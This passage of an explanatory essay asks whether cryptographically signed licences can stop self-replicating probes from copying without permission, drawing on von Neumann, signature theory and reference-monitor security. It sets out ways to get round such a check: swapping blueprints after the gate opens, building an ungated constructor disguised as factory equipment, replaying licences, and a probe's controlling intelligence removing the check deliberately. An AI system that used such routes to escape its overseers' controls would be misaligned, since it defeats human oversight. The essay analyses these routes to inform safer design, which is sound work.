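# Why unforgeable signatures cannot stop a self-replicating machine that builds copies without the check

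## Self-replicating probes and signed permission to copy

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that, on reaching another star, mines the local rock and builds more spacecraft like itself. Nobody has built one. The idea is attractive because a civilization would need to launch only a few. If every probe builds two copies, the fortieth generation alone numbers about a trillion, which is also why the civilization would want a way to limit the copying.

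Cryptography might provide a way to limit copying. The civilization that launches the first probe, here called the origin, keeps a secret key. It designs its probes to copy themselves only when they receive a replication licence, a message that permits a stated act of copying and carries a digital signature made with the origin's key. Nobody without the key can forge a licence. But this may not control copying, because a probe that can build machines may be able to build one that never checks for a licence. Readers need two things to judge that objection: John von Neumann's account of how a machine can reproduce, and the cryptographers' definition of a signature.

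### How a machine can copy itself

The mathematician and physicist von Neumann began studying machine reproduction in the late 1940s. He wanted to understand its logic, as the computer scientist Moshe Sipper recounts in *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* (1998), and had neither the tools nor the wish to build a working device.

The logical obstacle to self-replication is a regress. If a machine builds its copy from a blueprint it carries inside it, the blueprint is part of the machine, so a complete blueprint would seem to need a picture of itself, that picture a smaller picture, and so on. Sipper and James Reggia, writing in Scientific American (2001), compare this to asking an architect for a perfect plan of the architect's own studio, including the plan lying on the desk. If the blueprint must list every part of the machine and every one of its own symbols, using at least one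 symbol for each, it must be longer than itself.

Von Neumann's solution divides the machine into four parts. A constructor reads a description and builds whatever it specifies. A copier duplicates a description symbol by symbol, without interpreting the symbols. A controller switches the other two on in the right order. The fourth part is the blueprint, which in von Neumann's models is a tape. *M* denotes the constructor, copier and controller together, and *b(M)* denotes a tape that describes *M* but contains no description of a tape.

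To reproduce, the controller first starts the constructor on the tape *b(M)*, and the constructor builds a second *M*, complete except for its tape. The controller then starts the copier on the same tape to make a second *b(M)*. Finally, the controller puts the new tape into the new machine and releases the machine, so there are now two *M*s, each with its own *b(M)*.

So the machine uses its blueprint twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as data to duplicate. This avoids the regress because the copier duplicates the blueprint, which therefore doesn't need to contain a picture of itself. In the studio example, the plan includes a photocopier. The builders build the new studio with its photocopier, then copy the plan and leave the copy on the desk. The definitions aren't circular either, because the designer can finish *M* completely before anyone writes *b(M)*, and writing the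 tape doesn't change *M*. Living cells use their genes in the same two ways: they read them to make proteins, and they copy them without interpreting them. Sipper and Reggia point out that von Neumann drew this distinction several years before molecular biologists did.

Von Neumann's universal constructor is the important part for the argument about licences. It is a machine that can build anything within a broad class when given its description. He designed it in a cellular automaton, a grid of squares in which each square changes state step by step according to its own state and those of its neighbours. Each square had 29 possible states, and estimates of the constructor's size range from 50,000 to 200,000 squares. Sipper explains that the constructor uses an arm that extends into empty grid to build any pattern whose description fits on its tape. Self-reproduction is the special case in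 which the tape describes the constructor itself.

Universal construction is sufficient for a machine to copy itself, but not necessary. In 1984 Christopher Langton found a loop of only 86 squares on a grid that replicates and can build nothing else. This distinction matters later for constructors that build only approved designs. A probe, though, has to make mining gear, refineries, computers and engines out of whatever it finds, so its constructor is much closer to von Neumann's universal constructor than to Langton's loop.

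Designs for self-replicating machines moved from grids to spacecraft around 1980. In 1980, Robert Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* described a ship that sets down a "seed" factory of about 443 tons on arrival. Over about 500 years, the seed multiplies and grows into an industrial complex, which then builds new probes, each with a seed on board. NASA sponsored a study of self-replicating factories at about the same time. Also in 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that one alien civilization with such probes could fill the galaxy in a time that is short by the galaxy's standards, so the probes' absence here is evidence that no such civilization exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that a prudent civilization would think the probes too dangerous to build. These proposals all keep von Neumann's scheme, with a data store as the tape, an asteroid or a moon as the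 grid, and a factory as the constructor.

### What a signature is

A digital signature lets anyone confirm that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has altered it since. A signature scheme consists of three procedures:

- **Key generation** takes random numbers and produces a matched pair, a secret key *sk* and a public key *pk*.
- **Signing** takes *sk* and a message *m* and produces a signature *σ*, which is a string of bits.
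- **Verification** takes *pk*, *m* and *σ* and outputs either "accept" or "reject".

A signature scheme is correct if verification accepts every signature that the signing procedure makes with the matching key. Each signature depends on the whole message, so a signature copied from one message to a different one fails verification.

A password would be a poor way to authorise copying, because once the origin broadcast it, everyone listening would have it and could use it to authorise any copying by any probe. With signatures, the probe carries only the public key, so someone who captures a probe and takes it apart learns how to check licences but gets no help in forging them. The probe can also check a licence without contacting the origin, which is useful when an exchange of messages takes decades.

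Correctness alone is easy to achieve, since a procedure that accepts everything is correct. A signature scheme must also be unforgeable. The standard definition of unforgeability, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest introduced in 1988, uses a game between an attacker and a referee.

1. The referee generates a pair of keys, gives the attacker *pk* and keeps *sk*.
2. The attacker sends the referee messages of any wording, one at a time, and gets back a valid signature on each. The attacker can choose each message in the light of the earlier answers.
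3. The attacker then outputs one message *m\** with a purported signature *σ\**.
4. The attacker wins if verification accepts *σ\** on *m\** and the referee never signed *m\**.

The scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of forging a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. This definition favours the attacker, because a forgery counts even if the message is gibberish. In the case of probes, an adversary may have recorded every licence the origin ever sent and persuaded the origin to sign thousands of harmless messages the adversary wrote. The adversary still cannot produce a valid licence to copy that the origin never signed.

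The word "feasible" is necessary because verification is public, so an attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature until one passes. The scheme is protected by the amount of work this search takes. Cryptographers measure that work in bits, and each additional bit doubles it. The usual target is 128 bits. According to *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), a brute-force attack at that level would take enough energy to boil all the water on earth.

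### How secure signatures look in late 2026

The argument about licences assumes that signatures cannot be forged and that nobody steals the origin's key. If licensing fails even then, better cryptography will not fix it. Assuming unforgeable signatures is a somewhat bigger assumption at the end of 2026 than it was a year earlier.

Part of the reason is that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. Forging a signature is a search with a quick test for success, and any such search can be translated into 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values that satisfy a long list of three-part conditions. The hypothesis held that the hardest cases of 3-SAT take a time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs that it is false, which Cook (2026) reported the next day in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Anthropic's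 paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than *n*. This describes growth as *n* becomes very large, and the running time can still be impractically long. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only above 10^10000 variables, and no signature in use translates into a formula nearly that large. Researchers soon used the refutation to build attacks on elliptic curves, whose use in signatures relies on the difficulty of a problem called the discrete logarithm. Kanno (2026), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, worked through one of these attacks for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, and found that a single stage would take far more work than the best older method.

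How safe a signature looks today depends on which family it belongs to. The safety of signatures based on 256-bit elliptic curves is in doubt. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum schemes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and cited undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the agency's list of suspect algorithms that these curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, since the agency already preferred the alternatives. If the rumour Cook passes on is true, the curves' security drops from 128 bits to about 85, and a forgery would cost perhaps $100 million. Signatures based on lattices, a kind of regular grid in many dimensions, look safer. Anthropic found a new quantum attack on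 the type of lattice behind the main standard, ML-DSA, but CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest version. That is much worse than older attacks, which are already infeasible. The same assessment mentions classical attacks on structured lattices that use the October refutation, and calls them only slightly subexponential. Anthropic is nonetheless "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Hash-based signatures, such as the standard SLH-DSA, rest on the fewest assumptions. They need only a good hash function, a procedure that reduces any file to a short fingerprint, so attacks on curves or lattices don't apply to them. The October result applies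 to them in principle, as it does to any search, but if Voss's threshold is right it makes no difference at the sizes in use. An origin choosing a scheme now, for probes that will fly for thousands of years with the same public key on board, would probably choose a hash-based one with a wide security margin.

### A licence, from signature to construction

Suppose the origin wants probe 17, now at the star Tau Ceti, to build one more probe. The licence might read:

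> Probe 17 may build one probe, to be numbered 18, at Tau Ceti, from the blueprint with fingerprint 9f3a…c2.

The fingerprint is a short string, the hash of the blueprint. Nobody can feasibly find a second blueprint with the same hash, so the fingerprint ties the permission to one exact design. The fingerprint has to be in the licence because a designer could not in practice write a blueprint that contains its own fingerprint.

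The origin's public key sits in the memory of the verifier, the part of the probe that tests signatures. It also sits in the blueprint, because probe 18 will need it in turn. There is no reason to hide it in either place. The steps are these:

1. The origin signs the licence text with its secret key and transmits text and signature to Tau Ceti.
2. Probe 17 receives them and composes the same sentence afresh from its own data: its own number, the star in its navigation records, and a fingerprint that it computes on the spot from the blueprint it carries. From the message it takes only the number of the new probe.
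3. The verifier runs the verification procedure on the recomposed sentence, the received signature and the stored public key. If the origin wrote the licence for another probe, another star or another blueprint, the two sentences differ and the verifier rejects.
4. The verifier passes its result to the gate. The result is a single bit.
5. If the bit means "accept", the gate connects the constructor to its power supply. Otherwise the constructor stays off.
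6. The controller runs von Neumann's cycle. The constructor builds the new probe, the copier duplicates the blueprint, and the controller installs the duplicate and writes the number 18 into the new probe's memory.

Step 2 means the probe needs no separate routine to compare the licence's terms with its circumstances, because any mismatch shows up as an invalid signature.

The check, as the term is used here, consists of a verifier and a gate, and copying depends on a licence only if both work. The verifier is a calculation that gives the same answer for the same three inputs, whether it is done in a probe, on a laptop or on paper. The unforgeability game concerns only that answer. The gate is a mechanism that blocks copying when the verifier rejects, such as a switch in a power line or a branch in the controller's program. A probe with a perfect verifier but no gate would compute "reject"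 and keep building. If the gate worked but the verifier was faulty, the probe would sit idle until someone sent it a bad signature that happened to pass.

Von Neumann observed that the tape can describe another device *F* alongside *M*, and that the machine will then build *F* as well each time it reproduces. The check is added to a probe's design this way. If *V* is the verifier and *G* is the gate, the licensed probe is *M + V + G*, and it carries the tape *b(M + V + G)*. Probe 18 is built with its own check because the tape describes one.

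## Why a valid signature does not make anyone check it

If the tape in probe 17 described everything except the check, probe 18 would copy itself whenever it had the materials, whether or not anyone had signed anything. The argument that licences cannot control copying generalises this in five premises:

1. Unforgeability limits who can make a licence that a verifier accepts.
2. A licence affects construction only where a check stands in the way.
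3. In a replicator the check is itself a part, and the parent makes it.
4. A constructor that can build the probe can build the same probe without that part.
5. The probe without that part works and can replicate.

The signature scheme can therefore be perfect while unlicensed copies multiply. The argument shows only that this can happen, not why any probe would build a copy without the check.

### Where the cryptographic guarantee stops

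Premise 1 restates the definition of unforgeability. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, list four ways to break a signature scheme. In a total break, the attacker computes the secret key. In a universal forgery, the attacker finds another procedure that signs as well as the real one. In a selective forgery, the attacker forges a signature on one message chosen in advance. In an existential forgery, the attacker forges a signature on at least one message, which may be meaningless. All four give the attacker a signature that the signer never made, or the means to make one. A scheme that rules out existential forgery also rules out the other three.

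In symbols, the guarantee is that for every attacker with feasible computing power,

Pr[ Verify(*pk*, *m\**, *σ\**) = accept, and the signer never signed *m\** ] ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is negligibly small. This is a statement about the output of the verification procedure. The unforgeability game gives the attacker no move that consists of skipping verification and building a machine. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their attacker as an enemy "restricted to using the signature scheme in a natural manner", and a probe that never runs the verifier isn't using the scheme at all. In the same way, a passport office can make passports that nobody can fake, and people can still cross the border over the hills.

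The origin wants more than unforgeability. It wants every new probe to be one that it signed for, and that takes three steps:

- If a parent built a probe, a check opened the gate for that act of building.
- If a check opened the gate, then verification accepts a signature, under the origin's public key, on a true description of what the parent is building.
- If verification accepts such a signature, the origin made it.

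Cryptography supplies only the last of the three steps, so engineers have to supply the other two. Each step can fail in its own way, and people who discuss licensing easily confuse these failures.

A forger produces a new signature that passes the check, so the check works as designed but accepts a false licence. Acceptance then no longer shows that the licence came from the origin. The argument assumes that this never happens.

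An intruder can fool the check into opening the gate when it shouldn't, without forging anything. Suppose probe 17 builds probe 18 under a genuine licence and keeps no record of it. If somebody later replays the transmission, the sentence still matches and the signature still passes, so probe 17 builds a second probe numbered 18. Goldwasser and colleagues expressly exclude the reuse of a genuine signature from their definition of forgery. An intruder could also replace the public key in the verifier's memory and sign licences with the secret key that matches the new one, or corrupt the navigation records so that probe 17 composes the sentence for the wrong star. Careful design can deal with all of these attacks, for example by keeping a list of used licences and storing the public key in memory that nothing can rewrite.

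If the parent builds a new probe without the check, no verifier runs and nobody needs to forge a signature, so a longer key or a bug-free verifier program makes no difference. The five premises concern only this failure, so proving that nobody can forge the origin's signature, or that the verifier works, doesn't answer them.

### Two blueprints, two generations

Let *D* be the blueprint of the licensed probe and *D′* the same blueprint with the check left out. In the notation used so far, with *M* for the machinery that builds and copies,

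*D* = *b(M + V + G)* and *D′* = *b(M)*.

The gate in probe 17 is a switch in the constructor's power line, so deleting it would leave a gap in the line and cut the constructor's power. *D′* therefore has to specify a plain length of cable where *D* has the switch, but it needs no other redesign.

Probe 17, in the line of probes with *D*, is (*M + V + G*) + *D*. When it receives a licence, it builds probe 18, which is also (*M + V + G*) + *D*. Probe 18 waits until the origin signs a licence that names probe 18, then builds a third machine of the same kind. These two generations of descendants required two signatures, and if the origin had sent none, probe 17 would have no descendants.

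Suppose a probe with *D′* on its tape, (*M + V + G*) + *D′*, runs its constructor. Von Neumann's cycle then produces a child that is *M* + *D′*. The child has no gate, so it builds another *M* + *D′* as soon as it has gathered the materials, and the grandchild does the same. The origin's signature plays no part in what the child or grandchild builds.

The first build is different, because the parent still has a check that might prevent it. The licence contains the fingerprint of *D*, and *D′* has a different one, so a probe that computes the fingerprint from *D′* will reject it. The *D′* line can start only if the parent's check fails or the construction bypasses it. For instance, the controller might swap the tapes after the gate has opened. A single failure or bypass in any probe is enough to start the line, so the check has to hold in every probe for as long as the probes keep working.

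A missing check is much worse than a broken one, because the offspring of von Neumann's machines inherit changes in the description but not changes in the machine (Rocha, 2025, *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*). Suppose a probe's gate has jammed in the "on" position, but the probe still carries *D*. It builds unlicensed copies, but each copy has a working check, because *D* describes one, and so builds nothing. If the jammed probe builds one copy per century, it will have made 40 after 40 centuries. In the *D′* line, the copies have no check, so each also builds one copy per century. The total doubles every century and reaches about a trillion after 40, if all the machines keep working and find enough material.

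Von Neumann's remarks on mutation support premise 5. He considered a random change to one element of a machine made up of *M*, an additional device *F*, and a tape that describes both. A change in *M* usually stops the machine from reproducing properly, and a change in the part of the tape that describes *M* usually leaves the next generation sterile. If the change falls in the part that describes *F*, though, the machine reproduces as before and its descendants carry an altered device *F′*. The check is in the position of *F*, because the constructor, copier and controller need nothing from it except the power that comes through the gate. In the plain design, a machine that loses the check can therefore still reproduce, although the origin would want that loss to be fatal.

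Premise 4 is true if the constructor is universal, since it can then build both *M* and *M + V + G*. It also holds for many lesser constructors. Building *M* takes all but a few of the parts and operations that go into *M + V + G*, plus some cable. A constructor that carries out whatever its tape specifies, and can already make the whole probe, can probably build *M* too. The premise is false of a device like Langton's loop, which can build only itself, so a designer has some room to make it false.

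### The check as a reference monitor

The gap between a rule and its enforcement became a problem in computer security in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them would be writing their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented a panel's conclusions on the problem. The panel was most worried that a malicious user with legitimate access could modify the operating system so that it skipped the security controls.

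The panel recommended a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism that does this to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

One of the computers Anderson examined, a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system, failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. It was also vulnerable to tampering, since several teams had broken in.

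The probe's check best meets the requirement that it be small. The verifier is a short calculation and the gate is a switch, and engineers could test both thoroughly before launch. But Anderson wanted a small mechanism so that people could establish that it works correctly in all cases and always runs, and in a descendant this depends on the machinery that built the check. Anderson saw a version of this problem in software, where the compilers that produce security programs must be free of hidden trapdoors, or somebody must verify their output independently. In a replicating probe, *M* builds the child's check much as a compiler produces a program, and nobody is there to inspect the result. Verifying a descendant's check therefore requires verifying the whole probe and all its ancestors back to the launch.

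The tamper-proof condition is harder to meet. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, counts alteration by hand as tampering, along with alteration by a program, but the reference monitor prevents only the second. Anderson assumed that the Air Force would protect the equipment by other means. A user at a terminal could write a hostile program but couldn't open the computer and rewire it. A probe's tools for building a spacecraft can also rewire one, and the nearest guard may be light-years away. If the probe has to repair itself over thousands of years, it may need to be able to replace the gate.

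The requirement that the check always be invoked causes the most trouble. A probe uses its constructor for far more than copying. In Freitas's design, it would spend centuries building industry first. If the gate controls all construction, as it does in probe 17, a single licence lets a general-purpose factory run for centuries, and the gate does not control what it makes. If the gate controls only the making of probes, something has to recognise a probe among thousands of orders for beams, pumps and circuit boards. A child built without the check has no check to invoke.

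In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Fred Schneider (2000) proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it does is watch a system's steps and stop the system before it takes a forbidden one. A safety property is a rule that some "bad thing" never happens, where any violation occurs at a definite step and nothing the system does afterwards can undo it.

"No copying without a licence" is a rule of this kind, and it can be written as one of Schneider's security automata, simple machines that track what the target has done so far. The automaton needs two states, *unlicensed* and *licensed*, and starts in the first. A valid licence that the probe hasn't used before moves it to *licensed*, and building one probe moves it back. The *unlicensed* state has no transition for building a probe, so the target is stopped if it tries to build one. The rule is therefore simple enough to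 enforce, and the difficulty must lie in what the monitor needs from its surroundings.

Schneider lists several such requirements. One is that each new target must have a new copy of the automaton to watch it. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can create that copy each time it starts a program. In a replicator, the parent creates it by building from *D*, and a parent that builds from *D′* creates no such copy.

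The monitor must also be able to stop the target. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because no monitor can stop time from passing. Similarly, the parent's gate can cut the power to the parent's constructor, but it cannot stop a child that has already left.

Finally, the monitor must be isolated from the target and must see every relevant step, so someone has to identify every way of doing the forbidden thing. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden. A probe likewise has many ways to build another probe. It could make the parts one at a time as spares and assemble them later. Or it could build a second constructor with no gate, which might pass for factory equipment, and give that constructor *D′*. In that case,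 the parent's verifier and gate could both be working perfectly when the first unlicensed copy appears.

### What a reply would have to deny

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks licences can work has to reject at least one of them.

Rejecting premise 1 by arguing that real signatures are forgeable would not help, because a licence that anyone can forge provides even less control than one that a probe can ignore.

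Encryption is a reply to premise 2. If the origin encrypts the blueprint, a probe cannot build a copy without the key, so it gains nothing by leaving out a test.

The reply to premise 3 moves enforcement outside the replicator. Other machines would look for unlicensed copies and disable them, so enforcement would no longer depend on a check that the parent builds into each copy.

Premise 4 is open to several objections. The designer could restrict the constructor to approved designs. They could also hide the plans in sealed hardware or obfuscated programs, so that nobody can work out *D′* from what the probe carries. Or the origin could withhold a part that probes cannot make, so the constructor cannot finish any probe on its own.

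One objection to premise 5 is that a designer could make the finished probe depend on a signal from the origin, or tie the check so closely to the rest of the machine that a copy without it doesn't work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) suggests something like the second approach for machines that replicate by examining their own structure. Designers would spread the replication controls over many sites, so that a daughter machine without them wouldn't work. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) reports Tipler's similar view that engineers could build restrictions in so deeply that any mutated probe would be stillborn, and adds that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a short number computed from a file. It changes if the file does, so it would catch most copying errors. But some part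 of the probe has to compute the checksum and act on the result, and a blueprint can leave that part out too.

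## What would lead a probe to build a copy without the check

A random copying error could remove the check from a probe's blueprint, and selection could then favour the line of probes that carries the error. The intelligence that controls a probe, or an outsider who captures it, could also remove the check on purpose.

### The dispute over mutation

Michael Arbib, apparently the first scientist to propose self-replicating probes in the technical literature, raised the problem of copying errors in the same 1974 passage. He asked, "What if they start to mutate?", as Freitas and Merkle record.

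Tipler favoured the probes because they would explore the galaxy "with no further expense to the original species" (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell*, 2026). His critics saw a danger in machines that multiply without help from home. In a reader's letter in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), the physicist Gregory Benford objected that no template guarantees a perfect copy and that cosmic rays would keep altering the machines. He thought a wise society that launched them anyway would keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home, or roughly a thousand light-years.

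Sagan and Newman opposed building such probes in 1983. According to an older Centauri Dreams article, they considered the probes too much like viruses and assumed a much higher rate of copying than Tipler did. Keith Wiley describes the mutation they feared in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, which would lead the probes either to attack their home world or to exceed any reasonable limit on their reproduction. Losing the check would be one way to exceed that limit.

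Tipler answers that engineers can plan ahead, as evolution cannot, and make any mutant stillborn. That is a claim about what a good design could do, and it isn't true of probe 17. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, judges that the debate had no clear winner, although he finds Sagan's sociological explanations weak. Part of the dispute is about how many copies the probes make and how often a copy loses its check.

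### How often random error would remove the check

Most copying errors would not produce an unlicensed line, and many would stop the constructor. The dangerous errors disable the check and leave everything else working. If the gate is a branch in a program, a one-bit error may be enough to disable it. On the x86 processors common in personal computers, the short forms of "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit, and flipping it could make a gate open whenever the verifier rejects.

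Let *p* be the chance that one act of copying produces a probe that can still reproduce but whose blueprint no longer describes a working check. If the probes make *N* copies in all, and errors strike independently, then

expected number of such copies = *Np*,

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*).

Wiley estimates that *N* is about 100 billion, one copy for each star in the galaxy, and thinks the estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten. Nobody knows *p*, so the two rates below are only illustrations.

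| Copies made | Loss rate per copy | Expected losses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10^-9 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100 billion | 10^-9 | 100 | all but certain |
| 1 trillion | 10^-9 | 1,000 | all but certain |
| 10 billion | 10^-12 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 billion | 10^-12 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 trillion | 10^-12 | 1 | 63% |

These counts include only first losses, not the descendants. Keeping the chance of even one loss below one in a million would require *p* to be below 10^-17. The numbers also cover only the first spread through the galaxy. If probes wear out and need replacing every 10,000 years, a million years of upkeep adds another 10 trillion copies. Even at a loss rate of 10^-12, that means about ten more losses.

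Wiley thinks the danger is small and compares it to cancer. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of probe replications, and many people never get a malignant tumour. He concludes that the risk of a runaway line somewhere in the galaxy should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, before counting anything that engineers do better than evolution.

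This comparison assumes that copying a probe is as safe as dividing a cell. A cell usually needs several separate mutations to become cancerous, because independent controls restrain its growth. A probe with one check could lose it in one step. A tumour also dies with its host, whereas nothing similar would end a line of unlicensed probes.

Wiley's argument from engineering is better. A computer's memory chips leak charge and have to rewrite every bit many times a second, yet uncorrected errors are extremely rare. Freitas's probe would keep its description of itself in six separate data caches. Suppose each cache has a one-in-a-million chance of holding the wrong value for a particular bit, the caches fail independently, and the probe goes by the majority. The probe would then misread the bit only if at least four of the six caches were wrong, which has a probability of about 1.5 × 10^-23.

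A checksum gives similar protection. A 64-bit checksum has 2^64 possible values, so a randomly garbled blueprint has about one chance in 1.8 × 10^19 of matching the stored value. Even if all 100 billion copies contained an error, the chance that any of them would pass would be about one in 180 million.

That calculation assumes that the probe always makes the comparison and acts on it. If *s* is the chance that it doesn't, the loss rate per copy becomes

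*p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 2^-64].

With *p* at 10^-9 and *s* at one in a million, the expected number of losses among 100 billion copies is about 0.0001. Nearly all of this comes from skipped comparisons, so a longer checksum would make almost no difference. If the probe always skips the comparison, *s* is 1 and the expected number is 100 again, the same as with no checksum.

The fingerprint in the replication licence already works as a checksum on the parent's own blueprint. But the copier runs after the gate has opened, so the parent also has to compute the fingerprint of the finished duplicate before it releases the child. (Encryption could make this comparison less important, since a miscopied blueprint might decrypt to nonsense.)

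### Errors in the machinery

A probe can copy its blueprint perfectly and still build an imperfect copy of itself. Cutting, welding and weighing all have limited accuracy, and an inaccurate constructor builds an even less accurate one. Kowald (2016) points out in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that this decline can happen without a single bit changing in the probe's computers. Damage to a parent's machinery can therefore reach its descendants even in von Neumann's scheme, which uses a stored blueprint. If a machine instead copied its own structure by self-inspection, its offspring would inherit such damage directly.

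Kowald describes the decline with a deliberately simple model. After *n* generations a probe has the functional status

*S*(*n*) = *q*^*n*,

where *q* is slightly below 1. The time it takes to build the next probe is

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*_d),

where *k* sets the overall speed and *S*_d is the status at which replication stops altogether. As *S* falls towards *S*_d, the building time grows without limit. In Kowald's example each generation loses 5% of its function, replication stops at 10%, and the first copies take about 500 years. Replication breaks down after 45 generations. With stars 5 light-years apart and probes flying at a hundredth of the speed of light, the probes explore the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000, and they never get beyond 225.

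The breakdown is avoidable. Biologists who modelled the same problem in cells found a critical accuracy above which errors settle at a steady level, and living cells normally operate above it. Kowald argues that probe designers would choose to stay below it, because precision takes time and equipment, and people with limited lifespans have little interest in stars that their probes will reach after tens of thousands of years. That may be true of some civilizations, but staying below it would be a poor choice for one that worries about unlicensed copies, because the check's hardware would deteriorate along with the rest of the probe.

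The effect on licensing depends on whether the gate tends to fail on or off. If its contacts tend to weld together, later generations will build without permission until their constructors fail. Engineers can reduce this risk with a switch that cuts the power unless a current from the verifier keeps it on. But Kowald's breakdown cannot replace a licence, because if every probe built two copies, the 45th generation would number 35 trillion, given enough material and enough time for the very slow final rounds of copying.

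### A counter instead of a licence

A counter could limit copying without any message from home. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) bases one on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Human telomeres shorten each time a cell divides, and after roughly 50 divisions the cell stops dividing.

Ellery's machine stores its instructions in magnetic cores, small rings that each hold one bit, with a tail of blank cells in front. Each round of replication has four steps:

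1. The machine physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets the number of offspring in this round, normally two.
3. The machine assembles a blank memory for each offspring, with the shortened tail.
4. It copies the instructions into the blank memory.

The parent has to lose a cell from its tail as well as the offspring, because it survives replication, unlike a dividing biological cell. Ellery prefers physically removing cells to storing a number in software because removal is more robust. In an interview for Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he explained that the copier starts one position further along each time. Without a tail, it would therefore lose part of the instructions. A machine that has used up its tail produces a defective copy, much like Tipler's stillborn mutant.

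The length of the tail sets the final population. If every machine survives and has *r* offspring in each generation, there are (1 + *r*)^*i* machines after *i* generations. With two offspring, 13 generations give 3^13, or about 1.6 million machines, which matches Ellery's figure of 13 generations for a population of 1.5 million. With one offspring, it would take 20 or 21 generations. For the whole galaxy, Ellery proposes 24 generations, in which the first probe builds 48 offspring, and gives a population of 424 billion. The formula gives 3^24, or about 282 billion. Ellery's figure equals the sum of the populations from generation 0 to generation 24, which counts a surviving machine again in every generation.

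Ellery found a weakness in the second counter. If each machine had only one offspring per round, the tail would be enough. Two offspring need tails of the same length, so the machine has to build the second without shortening its tail again, and the counter has to stop it from building a third. If the counter sticks, the machine can keep building in the same round and never remove another cell. Ellery compares this to cancer. As a backup, he proposes storing a computer virus in the machine's memory. If the machine begins a third offspring, the virus starts and ruins the neural networks that control the machine. In his editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, Ellery adds that there must be several layers of protection, and that engineers have yet to explore them.

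A counter is a reasonable protection against faults, but it has the same problem as the licence if something redesigns the copy. A constructor that can make a memory with a tail of 12 cells can make one with a tail of 12,000. Tumours similarly lengthen their telomeres. According to Ellery, 85–90% of human tumours contain active telomerase, an enzyme that does this, and most of the others do it by copying DNA from one telomere to another.

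### Selection among variants

Selection can make a rare loss of the check common, though it doesn't cause the first loss. An unlicensed probe never waits for a signature, so its line grows faster than a licensed one if the two are otherwise equally good at copying. The difference is greatest when the origin stops issuing licences, because the licensed population then stops growing.

Suppose that happens when there are 100 billion licensed probes and one unlicensed one. The unlicensed line needs 37 doublings to outnumber the licensed probes. If each doubling takes 1,000 years, half for building and half for travel, as in Kowald's example without the decline, that would take 37,000 years, and the line would have spread about 185 light-years. At the local density of stars that Ellery gives, that volume contains roughly 100,000 stars, so there would be more than a million unlicensed probes at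 each. If each probe weighs 107,000 tons, as Freitas's does without fuel, those at one star would together weigh about as much as an asteroid five kilometres across, so a shortage of rock would not stop them early.

Some authors expect selection to go further and produce predators. In a letter in Physics Today, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued that some machines would eventually cannibalise others, because a finished machine is a richer and more accessible source of material than rock. They thought the machines' ability to recognise their own kind would sooner or later break down. Duncan Forgan later suggested, according to Universe Today, that probes might turn into predators and end up destroying themselves. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand had argued that predators would slow the probes' spread.

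Wiley replies that predators would have trouble catching anything, because the original probes spread outward at top speed and the predators also have to stop at each star to reproduce. This argument is convincing for probes at the edge of the expansion but less so for those that stay behind. In either case, the origin could not rely on predators to remove unlicensed probes, because a predator line that multiplies freely must have lost its own check and would also prey on licensed probes.

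Selection needs variants that offspring can inherit. If error correction keeps every blueprint identical, there are no such variants, which is why Ellery and a colleague proposed error-correcting codes in earlier work. Error correction therefore guards against both random error and selection, provided the comparisons always run. A probe that skips a slow comparison saves a little time on each copy, so selection could favour the loss of error correction itself.

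### Safety against accident and security against an adversary

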